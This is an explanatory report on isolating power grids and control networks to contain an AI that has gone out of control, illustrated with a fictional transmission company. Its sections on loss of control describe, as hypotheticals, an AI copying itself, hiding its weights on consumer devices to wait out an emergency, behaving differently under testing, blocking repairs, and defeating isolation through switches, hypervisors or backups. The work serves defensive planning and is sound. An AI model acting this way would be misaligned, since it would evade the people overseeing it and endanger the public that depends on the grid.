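# Isolating critical infrastructure to contain an AI that has gone out of control: segmented networks, air gaps and power-grid islands

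## What isolating infrastructure means and what it is meant to stop

Isolating infrastructure means cutting the links between a system that people depend on, such as a power grid, a waterworks or a pipeline, and the systems around it, while keeping the isolated part running. These links may carry data or the product itself, such as electricity, water or gas. Operators isolate systems for ordinary reasons, such as keeping ransomware on office computers from reaching the pumps, or saving part of a grid when a fault is bringing down the rest.

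Whether the same measures could work against an AI is a newer question. Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does. If that happened inside one infrastructure sector, operators might try containment, which means keeping the AI's actions and their physical effects inside a chosen boundary. The agencies that publish advice on isolation have mostly had human attackers in mind. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its foreign partners named state-sponsored intruders and cybercriminals as the threat in their July 2026 guide to isolating control systems. Much of the advice also applies to an AI, which could use the same routes in. But an AI may already be working on the control network with valid credentials, and a barrier at the network's edge does little to stop software already running behind it.

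### From the control room to the breaker

Power grids, waterworks and pipelines run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the pressure in a pipe or the output of a generator. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set-point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker, which acts on the process. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

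A transmission grid spreads this equipment over a whole region, so the control room monitors and operates it remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, a central server polls the field sites at a fixed interval, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and a small computer at each substation replies with its readings. The server displays the readings on the operators' screens, and the operators can send back a command to open a breaker or a new set-point for a power plant. These messages travel over telephone lines, fibre, radio or satellite links, any of which an intruder could use or an operator could cut.

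Protective relays are the exception to this back-and-forth. They detect faults and order circuit breakers to open, using their own local programming. A short circuit on a high-voltage line must be cleared in a fraction of a second, so a server that polls every five seconds would be far too late. Isolation can be considered partly because the relays still protect the lines when the SCADA link is gone. The relays are also a weakness, because in many substations the control server can reach them too.

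### Why a grid has to balance every second

A synchronous grid is an area whose generators all turn in step at one shared frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency changes whenever supply and demand differ. If customers draw more power than the plants feed in, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If the plants feed in too much, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. The energy stored in the spinning machines, called inertia, slows these changes but does not stop them.

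The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout, explains this tight coupling. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light and can't be stored economically in large quantities, so generators have to produce it the instant customers use it. Batteries have since loosened that constraint a little, but a grid that loses a big power plant still has only seconds to respond.

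ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, puts the outer limits for grid frequency in continental Europe at 47.5 and 51.5 Hz in its *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019). Operators start to act long before the frequency reaches those limits. According to *System frequency*, an explainer by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a deviation of just 0.02 Hz activates the first reserves, which respond within 30 seconds. A second automatic reserve relieves them within five minutes, and manually activated reserves follow after fifteen. If the frequency still keeps falling, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to bring demand down to the available supply. Below 47.5 Hz, power plants and networks disconnect, causing an outage. Disconnecting protects the plants, since a frequency that is too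 high or too low can damage large machines, according to the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid.

A recent disturbance in northern Virginia shows how a power grid relies on both automatic protection and data links. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took out a 230 kV line, and a relay automatically removed it from service, as it should. Nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own backup generators. The first group to leave the grid pushed the voltage up, which drove off more of them. PJM, which runs the grid in that part of the United States, saw demand drop from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and frequency rose. Its operators cut generation and had the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. They did this with a working SCADA system, which needs data links, so any plan to cut those links should take this into account.

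Failures also spread from one power line to another. Alternating current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance, so operators cannot steer it the way they steer water with a valve. When one line drops out, its share of the current shifts at once to the others, which may overheat and sag, perhaps into a tree, and then drop out too. In extreme cases, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained, generators fall out of step with one another and the grid splits into pieces, each with its own frequency.

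### An example company

A fictional regional transmission company in a 50 Hz synchronous grid illustrates the choices. Its customers draw 6,000 MW. Power plants in its area supply 5,100 MW, and the remaining 900 MW, or 15%, comes from neighbouring grids over eight tie-lines, power lines that join two grid areas. The tie-lines end at five of the company's substations.

The running generators have a combined rating of 6,000 MVA. This matches the demand figure only by coincidence, and the units differ. Megavolt-amperes measure apparent power, essentially voltage times current, while megawatts measure active power, the part that does useful work. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016) defines the power factor as the ratio of active to apparent power, which cannot exceed one. Here the machines deliver 0.85 MW for each MVA of rating. Engineers use the megawatts to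 check whether supply meets demand and the MVA rating to help estimate how much inertia the company has.

The company also uses an AI agent, which forecasts demand, schedules the plants and sends them set-points, meaning the output that each plant should hold. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and maintenance planning among the current uses of AI, but sending set-points goes well beyond both. One expert told Wilden that even now, few utilities could reconstruct which data an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why. If this agent went out of control, it could disturb the grid without breaking into anything. It could order the plants to produce 300 MW too little, and that order would look like any other on the network.

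### What each kind of isolation cuts

Network segmentation divides a computer network into zones with few connections between them, each guarded, usually by a firewall that lets through only approved traffic. Stouffer and colleagues advise permitting connections only between adjacent zones, so that an office computer cannot reach a plant controller directly. A data diode is stricter because it lets data pass in only one direction, so a control room behind one can send readings out but receive nothing back. Segmentation cuts most data paths but deliberately leaves open some that the business needs, and in the example company these would probably include the channel that carries the agent's set-points.

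An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and all others. People sometimes forget that this includes radio links. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), part of a mailing-list discussion of the standard wording, quotes a proposal to specify that the two systems "are not connected physically or wirelessly". Data can still cross, but only when a person carries it, typically on a USB stick. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts infected removable media among the risks of operating in isolation, partly because the machines that scan those media for malicious code may stop receiving updates.

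Few companies keep an air gap in place all the time. The Australian guide calls for the ability to create one when needed, and it distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means that two networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation means that staff can disconnect a system and keep operating it. A control network with its own cables and switches may still fail an hour after disconnection because it relied on the office network for its clock signal or log-in service. Staff therefore need an isolation point, a place prepared in advance where they can cut a connection and the system behind it keeps working.

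An electrical island is a part of a grid that has separated from the rest and must balance its own supply and demand. To make one, the company would have to open the breakers on all eight tie-lines. With seven open, its area would still be synchronised with its neighbours, and the full 900 MW would flow through the last line until a relay tripped it. The European Commission's definition of island operation also requires at least one power plant or direct-current link to supply the separated part and control its frequency and voltage.

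Engineers sometimes split a grid deliberately along chosen lines so that the parts survive. This is called controlled islanding, and Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, class it among the ways to stabilise a system just after a disturbance. They also point out that remotely controllable breakers are already a normal part of modern grids, so the switching itself needs little new hardware. That helps containment, but an AI with access to SCADA might close the breakers again after the control room opens them.

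Opening a tie-line stops the flow of power but not data. Many utilities run optical fibre along the same towers as the conductors, and the fibre still carries traffic when the line is dead. Likewise, unplugging every network cable from the company's control centre would not stop the 900 MW from flowing in.

### Three aims that are easily confused

When someone proposes to "isolate the grid" from an AI, they could be after any of three results.

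They may want to stop the AI from operating the equipment, so that it can no longer send set-points to plants or commands to breakers. Which data links they need to cut depends heavily on where the AI runs. If the example company's agent runs in a distant data centre, cutting the link to the control centre stops it from controlling the plants. If it runs on a server inside the control network, that cut leaves it connected to the plants, and staff would also need to cut the connection between that server and the plants.

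Or they may want to stop the AI from reaching systems outside the sector, such as banks, telephone networks or other companies' servers to which it might copy itself. This aim also concerns data, but isolation helps in the opposite case, when the AI runs inside the control network and a cut around that network confines it. An AI in a data centre elsewhere would lose access to the grid's control systems but could still reach the rest of the internet.

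The remaining aim is to stop physical damage from cascading to neighbouring grids, and only an electrical cut does this directly. The 2003 blackout gives some evidence that electrical boundaries work. It hit an area with about a tenth of the load of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. The western and Texan grids stayed up. They connect to the Eastern Interconnection only through a few direct-current ties, which carry power without keeping the two sides synchronized. Those boundaries were permanent, however, so no operator had to create them in a hurry with hundreds of megawatts flowing across.

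| | Stops the AI from operating the equipment | Stops the AI from reaching systems outside the sector | Stops damage from cascading to neighbouring grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented network | Partly, if the AI is in another zone | Partly; approved connections stay open | Only indirectly, by blocking harmful commands |
| Air gap | Yes, if the AI is on the far side of the gap | Yes, if the AI is inside, except by removable media | Only indirectly, by blocking harmful commands |
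| Electrical island | No | No | Yes, if every tie-line opens and stays open |

The aims can also conflict. Stouffer and colleagues describe how the loss of a microwave network that carries a grid's SCADA traffic could cause a blackout. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades across the grid. Their scenario concerns a breakdown, but a deliberate cut would remove the same monitoring and control if nobody had prepared for it. An operator who rushed to cut an AI off from the plants might therefore cause the kind of physical damage that islanding is supposed to keep from the neighbours. Islanding alone would protect the neighbours but leave the AI in control of 5,100 MW of generation, in a smaller grid where each wrong set-point moves the frequency further. To achieve all three aims, the example company would have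 to cut the data paths and open the eight lines, and its staff would then be running the plants by telephone with 900 MW too little power.

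## Working out what a given cut would stop

Before staff cut anything, they need to know where the AI runs and what it can reach. The same cut can lock an AI out of the power plants, lock it in with them, or make no difference. The symptoms are little help in locating the AI, because a plant that produces too little looks the same on the operators' screens whether the order came from a server in the next room or a data centre abroad.

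### What AI does in infrastructure today

Most AI in infrastructure predicts and advises. Nine government agencies from seven countries listed the typical uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in December 2025. Their list follows the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial company's computers into layers, from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Some controllers next to the equipment run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. Higher up, models search SCADA data for early signs of a fault, predict when machines will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models mostly work at the top, on data exported from the control network. The layers are much the same in a waterworks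 or a pipeline company, where the models would monitor pumps and compressors instead of generators.

Grid operators are interested in real-time advice from AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give control-room staff recommendations during critical moments. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is now funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators as they work. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more cautious, calling the technology's potential "enormous" but not expecting it to be realised overnight.

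Direct control by AI is rarer, and good figures are hard to find. Robert M. Lee, head of the security company Dragos, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee doesn't say how many, and his company sells the kind of monitoring he recommends.

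The 2025 guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary, and the example company goes against it by letting its agent send set-points to the plants without waiting for approval.

CISA and its partners also ask operators to keep an inventory of every AI component and whatever relies on it, and to log each AI's actions under its own identity. If the example company's plants were producing 300 MW too little, staff could search the log for the agent's orders and replace them. The inventory can be hard to compile because some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function. CISA and its partners therefore suggest asking suppliers where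 their models run, whether the product works without a constant connection, and under what conditions the operator can switch the AI off. Without those answers, a cut might disable a device that nobody knew depended on the cloud.

### The AI runs in a supplier's cloud

Suppose the example company rents its agent from a supplier with servers in a distant data centre. The company can close its connection to the data centre on its own, which stops new orders from the agent at once. If the network is segmented, staff can close that one connection and leave the others open. An air gap around the whole control network also closes any connection missing from the inventory, but it cuts staff off from every other outside service they use.

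The agent's orders stay in effect after the connection is cut, because a plant holds its last set-point until someone changes it. If the agent had already told the plants to produce 300 MW too little, they would go on producing 4,800 MW instead of 5,100. Imports would rise from 900 to about 1,200 MW, as long as the neighbours could cover the difference. Staff would therefore have to send corrected set-points after the cut, by telephone if necessary. If they opened the tie-lines before doing this, the area would be short of 1,200 MW, or 20% of demand.

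The agencies prefer a design that avoids most of these problems. The control network pushes data out to the AI, which has no standing access back in, and a data diode can enforce this. The design suits a forecasting tool, whose output a person can read and act on. Automatic set-points need a return path into the control network, so the example company can't have them if it keeps the link strictly one-way.

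All this assumes the agent has stayed in the cloud. If it has used its connection to install software on the control network, cutting that connection comes too late.

### The AI runs inside the control network

If the agent runs on the company's own servers, a cut around the control network protects other companies and sectors but leaves the agent inside with the plants. It would also lock out the supplier's engineers, who may know best how to stop the agent.

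Staff would do better to cut inside the network, between the agent's server and the machines that pass set-points to the plants. A segmented network has a guarded connection there that they can close. In a flat network, where every computer can reach every other, they would have to find the right cables. Switching off the server is simplest, provided that they know which one it is and the agent hasn't copied itself to others. The small models on substation controllers are less of a worry because these controllers have far too little computing power to run a model that could plan an escape, though they could still run a short script that the agent had left behind.

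If staff can't stop the agent in any of these ways, it keeps control of 5,100 MW of generation, and the electrical cut becomes more important. The eight tie-lines carry a total of 900 MW, an average of about 112 MW each. If the agent shut down every plant, each line would have to carry an average of 750 MW to keep all customers supplied. Lines not built for that would trip one after another. Opening all eight beforehand would protect the neighbours from the sudden extra demand, but the company's own customers would still lose power.

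Staff will hesitate to switch off an agent if they cannot do its work themselves. CISA and its partners call for every AI-enabled process to have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they would need during an outage. In his World Economic Forum article, Lee similarly advises companies to document their AI dependencies and stay able to run without AI. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

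### Copies already run outside the sector

Once copies of the AI run on computers elsewhere, no cut around the power sector can contain it. The cut can still protect the sector's equipment by keeping the copies out, provided none is already inside. Testing AI agents against defended networks could show how well this would work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail altogether if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

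Reconnecting is the harder part. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how an AI could wait out the emergency. It might split up its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hide them on many consumer devices. A small program would then scan the news for signs that the authorities were relaxing their measures, and restart the AI when it found them. The scenario is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that an AI spread over so many devices would run very slowly. But if it happened, a company that disconnected for a week would face the same threat when it reconnected, unless someone had removed the copies in the meantime.

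An electrical island could also protect the example company from failures in neighbouring grids. Copies that got into neighbouring control rooms might bring those grids down, and the company could open its tie-lines to avoid going down with them. It would certainly lose 900 MW of imports to avoid a possible loss of all 6,000 MW. That trade is reasonable only if the neighbouring grids are already failing, rather than merely at risk.

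### Many operators use the same model

Suppose neighbouring grid companies rent the same model from the same supplier, and a faulty update makes every copy order too little generation. A single company that is 300 MW short can import the difference. If ten companies are each 300 MW short at the same time, the total shortfall is 3,000 MW, and the neighbours they would usually import from are short too. Cutting the companies' networks off from each other would not help, because each company received the fault directly from the supplier.

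A software failure on 19 July 2024 gives an idea of how this might go, although AI did not cause it. The American security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon program, which has deep access to customers' Windows computers to watch for intruders. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

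CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which helped only the computers that had not yet installed it. For many of the others, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

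Computers that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes escaped the failure. Cutting an operator off from its supplier can therefore protect against a shared failure, but only if the cut comes before the bad update. In practice, that means installing updates late, or on a few machines first. Once the bad update had arrived, the example company's best option would be to go back to scheduling its plants without the agent. After correcting its own output, it could also open the tie-lines to protect itself from its neighbours' shortage, but it would then have to do without the 900 MW.

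The comparison probably makes the problem look easier than it would be with an AI. A crashed computer is easy to notice, whereas a model that kept sending plausible but wrong set-points might go unnoticed for hours. An AI might also try to prevent repairs, which none of the 8.5 million crashed machines did.

### How emergency plans define the problem

Somani and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for autonomous, general-purpose AI and for failures of oversight with potentially catastrophic results. They divide the response into detection, escalation, and containment with mitigation, and find gaps in all three. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, but a model may behave differently when tested. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential for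 containment but possibly insufficient, and they want AI developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" measures.

Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition of loss of control, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that underproduces by 300 MW until someone switches off its server would not qualify. He focuses on the response once such an event has begun. Containment comes first and only has to stop the AI from operating freely. Threat neutralisation, which means removing the AI or making it harmless, comes next and has to be complete before anyone lifts the containment measures. Recovery follows.

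Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems interact or from overdependence on them. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate steps of growing severity, each kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that are automatic, prepared in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity.

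| Class | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of single systems | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human approval |
| 1: significant restriction | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting cross-border links |

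Under this scheme, closing the example agent's cloud connection would fall into Class 0. Cutting a whole country's power companies off from outside networks would fall into Class 1. Gruetzemacher proposes that the threshold for each class should roughly match the damage its measures would do. For the example company, opening the tie-lines therefore makes sense only if the AI threatens more harm than a 900 MW shortage would cause.

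His framework only partly fits the isolation of infrastructure, because he mainly wants to deprive the AI of what it needs to survive, including electricity, while operators who isolate a grid want to keep the electricity flowing. An island that worked perfectly would still supply any data centre inside it, even one that hosted the AI, unless someone separately cut that building's power.

He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one leaves the system disconnected. That suits a data centre, but a grid company that lost its SCADA links this way would risk the kind of blackout that Stouffer and colleagues describe.

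### Why the global alternatives look worse

Isolating one sector is a modest measure, and it looks more appealing when compared with the options for stopping an AI everywhere. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three such options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Each is meant for an extreme case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

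One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Even then the result would be uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and many data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse might also wreck the power grid that people would need to respond, and the launches would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

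Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though it would also cut off the people fighting the AI, and Vermeer doubts that it could be complete. Authorities could try to stop the large network providers from announcing routes, which tell other networks where to send traffic, but they would need control over nearly all of these providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Or they could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and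 satellites would remain.

The last option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. A program strong enough to beat an uncontrolled AI might itself be hard to control.

He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. He puts more hope in preventing such a crisis and in planning ahead with partners, so that local, regional and national responses can start quickly. Isolating a sector is one such response. The example company owns its side of every connection it would need to cut, and its tie-lines end at five of its substations. It doesn't need the consent of foreign network providers, and it can reverse the cut if the alarm is false.

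Vermeer's paper is not evidence that such a cut would work, though, because he deliberately left out local measures such as network segmentation. He did call them "likely critical elements of an overall strategy". His three options are meant to stop an AI wherever it runs, whereas a cut around the power companies would at best keep it away from the power plants.

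## Dividing a control network so that it can be cut off

A company has usable isolation points in an emergency only if its engineers sorted the computers into groups and limited the connections between them long before.

### Layers, zones and conduits

The usual starting point is the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by function. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, the controllers that run them are at level 1, and the SCADA servers and operators' screens are at level 2. Level 3 covers work for the whole site, such as scheduling production and storing past readings. Business systems, such as billing and email, are at level 4 and above. If traffic can pass only between neighbouring levels, an intruder in the email server must cross several boundaries to reach a circuit breaker. Staff can also disconnect the network at any of these boundaries.

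The example company's agent fits this model badly. Scheduling plants is level 3 work, but the agent's orders go down to the plants' controllers. Sorting by function also puts the agent on the same level as the archive of past readings, even though the archive could do far less harm.

The IEC 62443 standards add a second way of sorting equipment, by risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops them with ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation. They began in industrial automation, and the energy sector later adopted them. The IEC explains that a zone is a group of equipment based on risk, and a conduit carries communication between two zones. According to Cisco's *IoT Security Lab*, the standards start from a model with five functional levels and then divide those levels into zones and conduits.

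In the example company, the agent's server could be a zone of its own. Its only conduit would lead to the machine that passes set-points to the plants, and staff would close that conduit to stop the agent's orders.

While the conduit is open, a firewall there can inspect the traffic. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with foreign partners in 2026, describes firewalls that can distinguish a command to read a value from a command to change one. The NCSC also recommends checking that the values are within expected limits. This check would catch an order to shut down a large plant at noon, but it might well miss a shortfall of 300 MW spread over many plants, because each order would look normal by itself.

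### What the security levels mean

IEC 62443 defines four security levels according to how strong an attacker a zone or conduit should withstand. Schneider Electric's documentation page *IEC 62443 Standard* matches each level to a type of threat. Level 1 protects against mistakes by people with no attack skills. Level 2 protects against cybercriminals and lone hackers with general skills and simple tools. Level 3 protects against groups such as hacktivists or terrorists, who know industrial control systems and use sophisticated attacks. Level 4 protects against nation states that can run a long campaign with teams from several disciplines.

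A zone's level is a list of seven numbers, one for each basic requirement: identification of users, control over what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. One of IEC's examples is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). Such a zone has strong checks on who logs in but little protection for confidentiality, which may be sensible if its data are only voltages and pump speeds.

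The fifth number, restricted data flow, matters most for isolation. One of its requirements, network segmentation, becomes stricter with each level. At level 1, engineers have to separate control networks from other networks logically, through software settings. Level 2 adds physical segmentation, and level 3 adds the ability to run network services without any connection to the business network. At level 4, the most critical control networks must also be isolated from the less critical ones. The security company Trend Micro explains that these requirements are cumulative, so a system that fails the level 2 requirement can't reach level 3 by meeting the others.

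Engineers set a target security level for each zone, then measure the level it actually meets. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, recommends closing any gap through upgrades or compensating controls. Compensating controls are common because power companies keep equipment for decades. An old controller may not support passwords, for example, but the company can put a firewall in front of it.

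An AI is hard to place on this scale because the four levels assume that expert skill comes with a large organisation behind it, whereas an AI might have the skill without needing a team. The levels are also mostly about keeping attackers out, and the example company's agent already has access. Against such an agent, the most useful of the seven requirements is probably control over what users may do, since it still applies after they log in.

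### Deciding what belongs inside the boundary

*CI Fortify*, a July 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, turns these ideas into a six-step procedure. The first four steps produce a map, the fifth builds the isolation points, and the sixth is a plan for using them.

The first step is to identify the vital systems, the smallest set that can deliver the service. For the example company, these would include the SCADA servers, the substation controllers and the links between them. The company also has to decide early whether it can do without its AI agent. If it counts the agent as vital, the agent belongs inside the boundary, and a later cut will leave it connected to the plants. If staff can schedule the plants by hand, the agent can stay outside.

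Next, the company identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and sets a delivery target that meets their needs. ASD suggests expressing the target in megawatts and quality of power. The company's own plants supply 5,100 MW, so it couldn't promise more than that on a day when it also had to open its tie-lines.

The third step is to group systems that are equally critical and face similar threats, which yields the zones.

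Staff record every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including the office network, cloud services, suppliers' remote access and other utilities. They also record any radio, satellite or mobile links these connections use. For each connection, they note who owns it, what data it carries, how long the company could manage without it and whom to call in an emergency. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside a control network may be missing from the diagrams.

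Neighbouring companies should take part in the mapping too. They may rely on the company's readings from the eight tie-lines, so cutting its network off to protect it could leave them with less information. ASD advises operators to work through these dependencies with them in advance. To limit new connections, NCSC recommends a written business case for each one, including whether it would make isolation harder.

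### Barriers from weakest to strongest

ASD ranks virtual networks lowest and full physical isolation highest, with encryption and data diodes in between. It does not rank those two against each other, and they solve different problems.

A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets several networks share one switch, which keeps their traffic apart by labelling it. The separation exists only in the switch's settings, so anyone who takes over the switch can remove it, and an AI could do so remotely. ASD calls such administrative controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim step towards stronger ones. Software that manages a whole network centrally has a similar weakness, since a single compromise could affect the settings of many devices.

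Grid operators often rent connections to distant sites from telecommunications carriers, and ASD tells them to treat every carrier as potentially hostile. They should encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device at the edge of the control network, rather than rely on encryption built into the OT devices. An intruder in the carrier's network then can't read or forge the messages, but could still block them. A company's own fibre is better. If the example company has fibre along its towers, it can reserve a pair of strands for control traffic and keep office data off them.

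A data diode uses hardware to restrict traffic to one direction. In a typical design, one side has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. ASD considers diodes safer than ordinary network gateways if engineers install them properly. Installation can go wrong because many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by blocking that reply.

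A diode also doesn't check the data that pass through it. NCSC advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and letting software on the trusted side handle the exchange, because this recreates a two-way connection. If the example company used one diode to send readings to the agent and another to bring set-points back, it would still be taking orders from the agent.

Physical separation is the strongest option because the networks share no equipment that could be reconfigured or crossed. ASD regards it as a precondition for physical isolation. In its announcement of the guide, CISA (2026) called physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution". It is also the most disruptive, because people have to do the work that systems used to do by exchanging data.

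ASD concedes that completely isolating every site may be unworkable for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or have widely scattered sites. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a note from the US water sector's security information centre, says many water utilities are in this position. ASD advises such operators to strengthen the boundary as far as possible and to be able to rebuild vital systems quickly. This is reasonable advice against ransomware, but it offers less protection against an AI that is still at large after the rebuild, because the connection it used will still be there.

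The example company can probably separate its control centre completely, but a remote substation's only link may be a carrier's line.

### Shared services that break a cut

Two networks with separate cables may still depend on the same servers. These dependencies are easy to overlook until the connection is gone.

The log-in service is a common example. If a server in the office network checks passwords, operators may be unable to log in to their own control system after a cut. Name services cause a similar problem. If a SCADA server has only a substation's name, it must look up the network address on another server. If that other server is on the far side of the cut, the substation may disappear from the screens even though the line to it is intact.

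Computers also set their clocks by a shared source. After a cut, the clocks gradually drift apart until two substations' records of a fault no longer line up and some log-in systems refuse connections. Digital certificates, which machines use to prove their identity to each other, can expire during a long isolation. A one-afternoon test would miss these failures, but TechInformed reports that CISA wants operators to be able to run isolated for weeks to months.

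Virtual machines are harder to separate. One physical server can run several of them, each behaving like a separate computer, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. If the SCADA server and an office server share a physical machine, unplugging the network cable does not fully separate them, because an AI that took control of the hypervisor could reach both. Shared storage carries a similar risk, since both networks read and write the same disks.

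If the only backups of the controllers' settings are in the office network, staff can't use them to restore a damaged controller once the control network is cut off. If the AI can reach the backups, staff also can't be sure that it hasn't altered them.

ASD recommends giving the control network its own version of each service. In a summary of measures for all operators, the web edition of the guide adds that they should manage backup power, cooling and physical security systems from their most critical networks. Otherwise, someone on the office network could switch off the cooling in the control centre's server room.

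### Cutting in five stages

The sixth step is a plan for cutting connections gradually, starting with the least important. ASD illustrates this with a five-stage plan for a fictional transmission company. The table applies those stages to this report's example company, with a boundary around its control centre, its substations and its links to the plants.

| Stage | What staff cut | What the company loses | Effect on the AI agent |
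|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control network | Engineers on call can't fix faults from home | None, unless it uses a remote worker's account |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Specialists have to go to the control room or a substation | None, unless it uses an office account |
| 3 | All links between the control network and other kinds of network | Cloud services and live data for the business systems | An agent in the cloud can't send orders; one inside still can |
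| 4 | Lower-priority links to other companies' control networks | Some readings from neighbouring grids | An agent inside has fewer ways out |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Automatic data exchange with neighbours and grid coordinators | An agent inside has no network route out but can still control the plants |

The 900 MW of imports keep flowing through all five stages, because none of them opens a tie-line.

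This order makes sense against an intruder who comes in through remote access, but less sense against an agent in a supplier's cloud. Stages 1 and 2 would cut off the company's on-call engineers, perhaps when it needed them most, while the agent could go on sending orders until stage 3. The company would do better to close the agent's own conduit first. NCSC calls this application- or service-specific isolation, and it works only in a network with proper controls between its parts. In a flat network, staff can do little except disconnect the whole site.

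Even stage 5 isn't enough to contain an agent inside the control network. ASD recommends isolation points within critical networks, which can contain an attack and shorten the time needed to remove the intruder. The conduit around the agent's server would be one of these points, although the five stages don't include it.

ASD wants operators to define in advance what triggers each stage. Its triggers relate to a worsening cyber threat, which may build over days. An AI could act much faster, so the example company would need triggers that staff can recognise within minutes. One trigger could be a set-point that arrives at a plant but is missing from the agent's log.

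The guide requires any gradual plan to keep total isolation as its final aim. NCSC is more willing to make exceptions. It advises operators to identify data flows whose loss could endanger people or have national consequences, and to keep those running through hardware such as data diodes. At stage 5, the example company could use a diode to keep sending its tie-line readings to its neighbours. They would get much of what they need without anyone gaining a way in, but the company wouldn't receive their readings.

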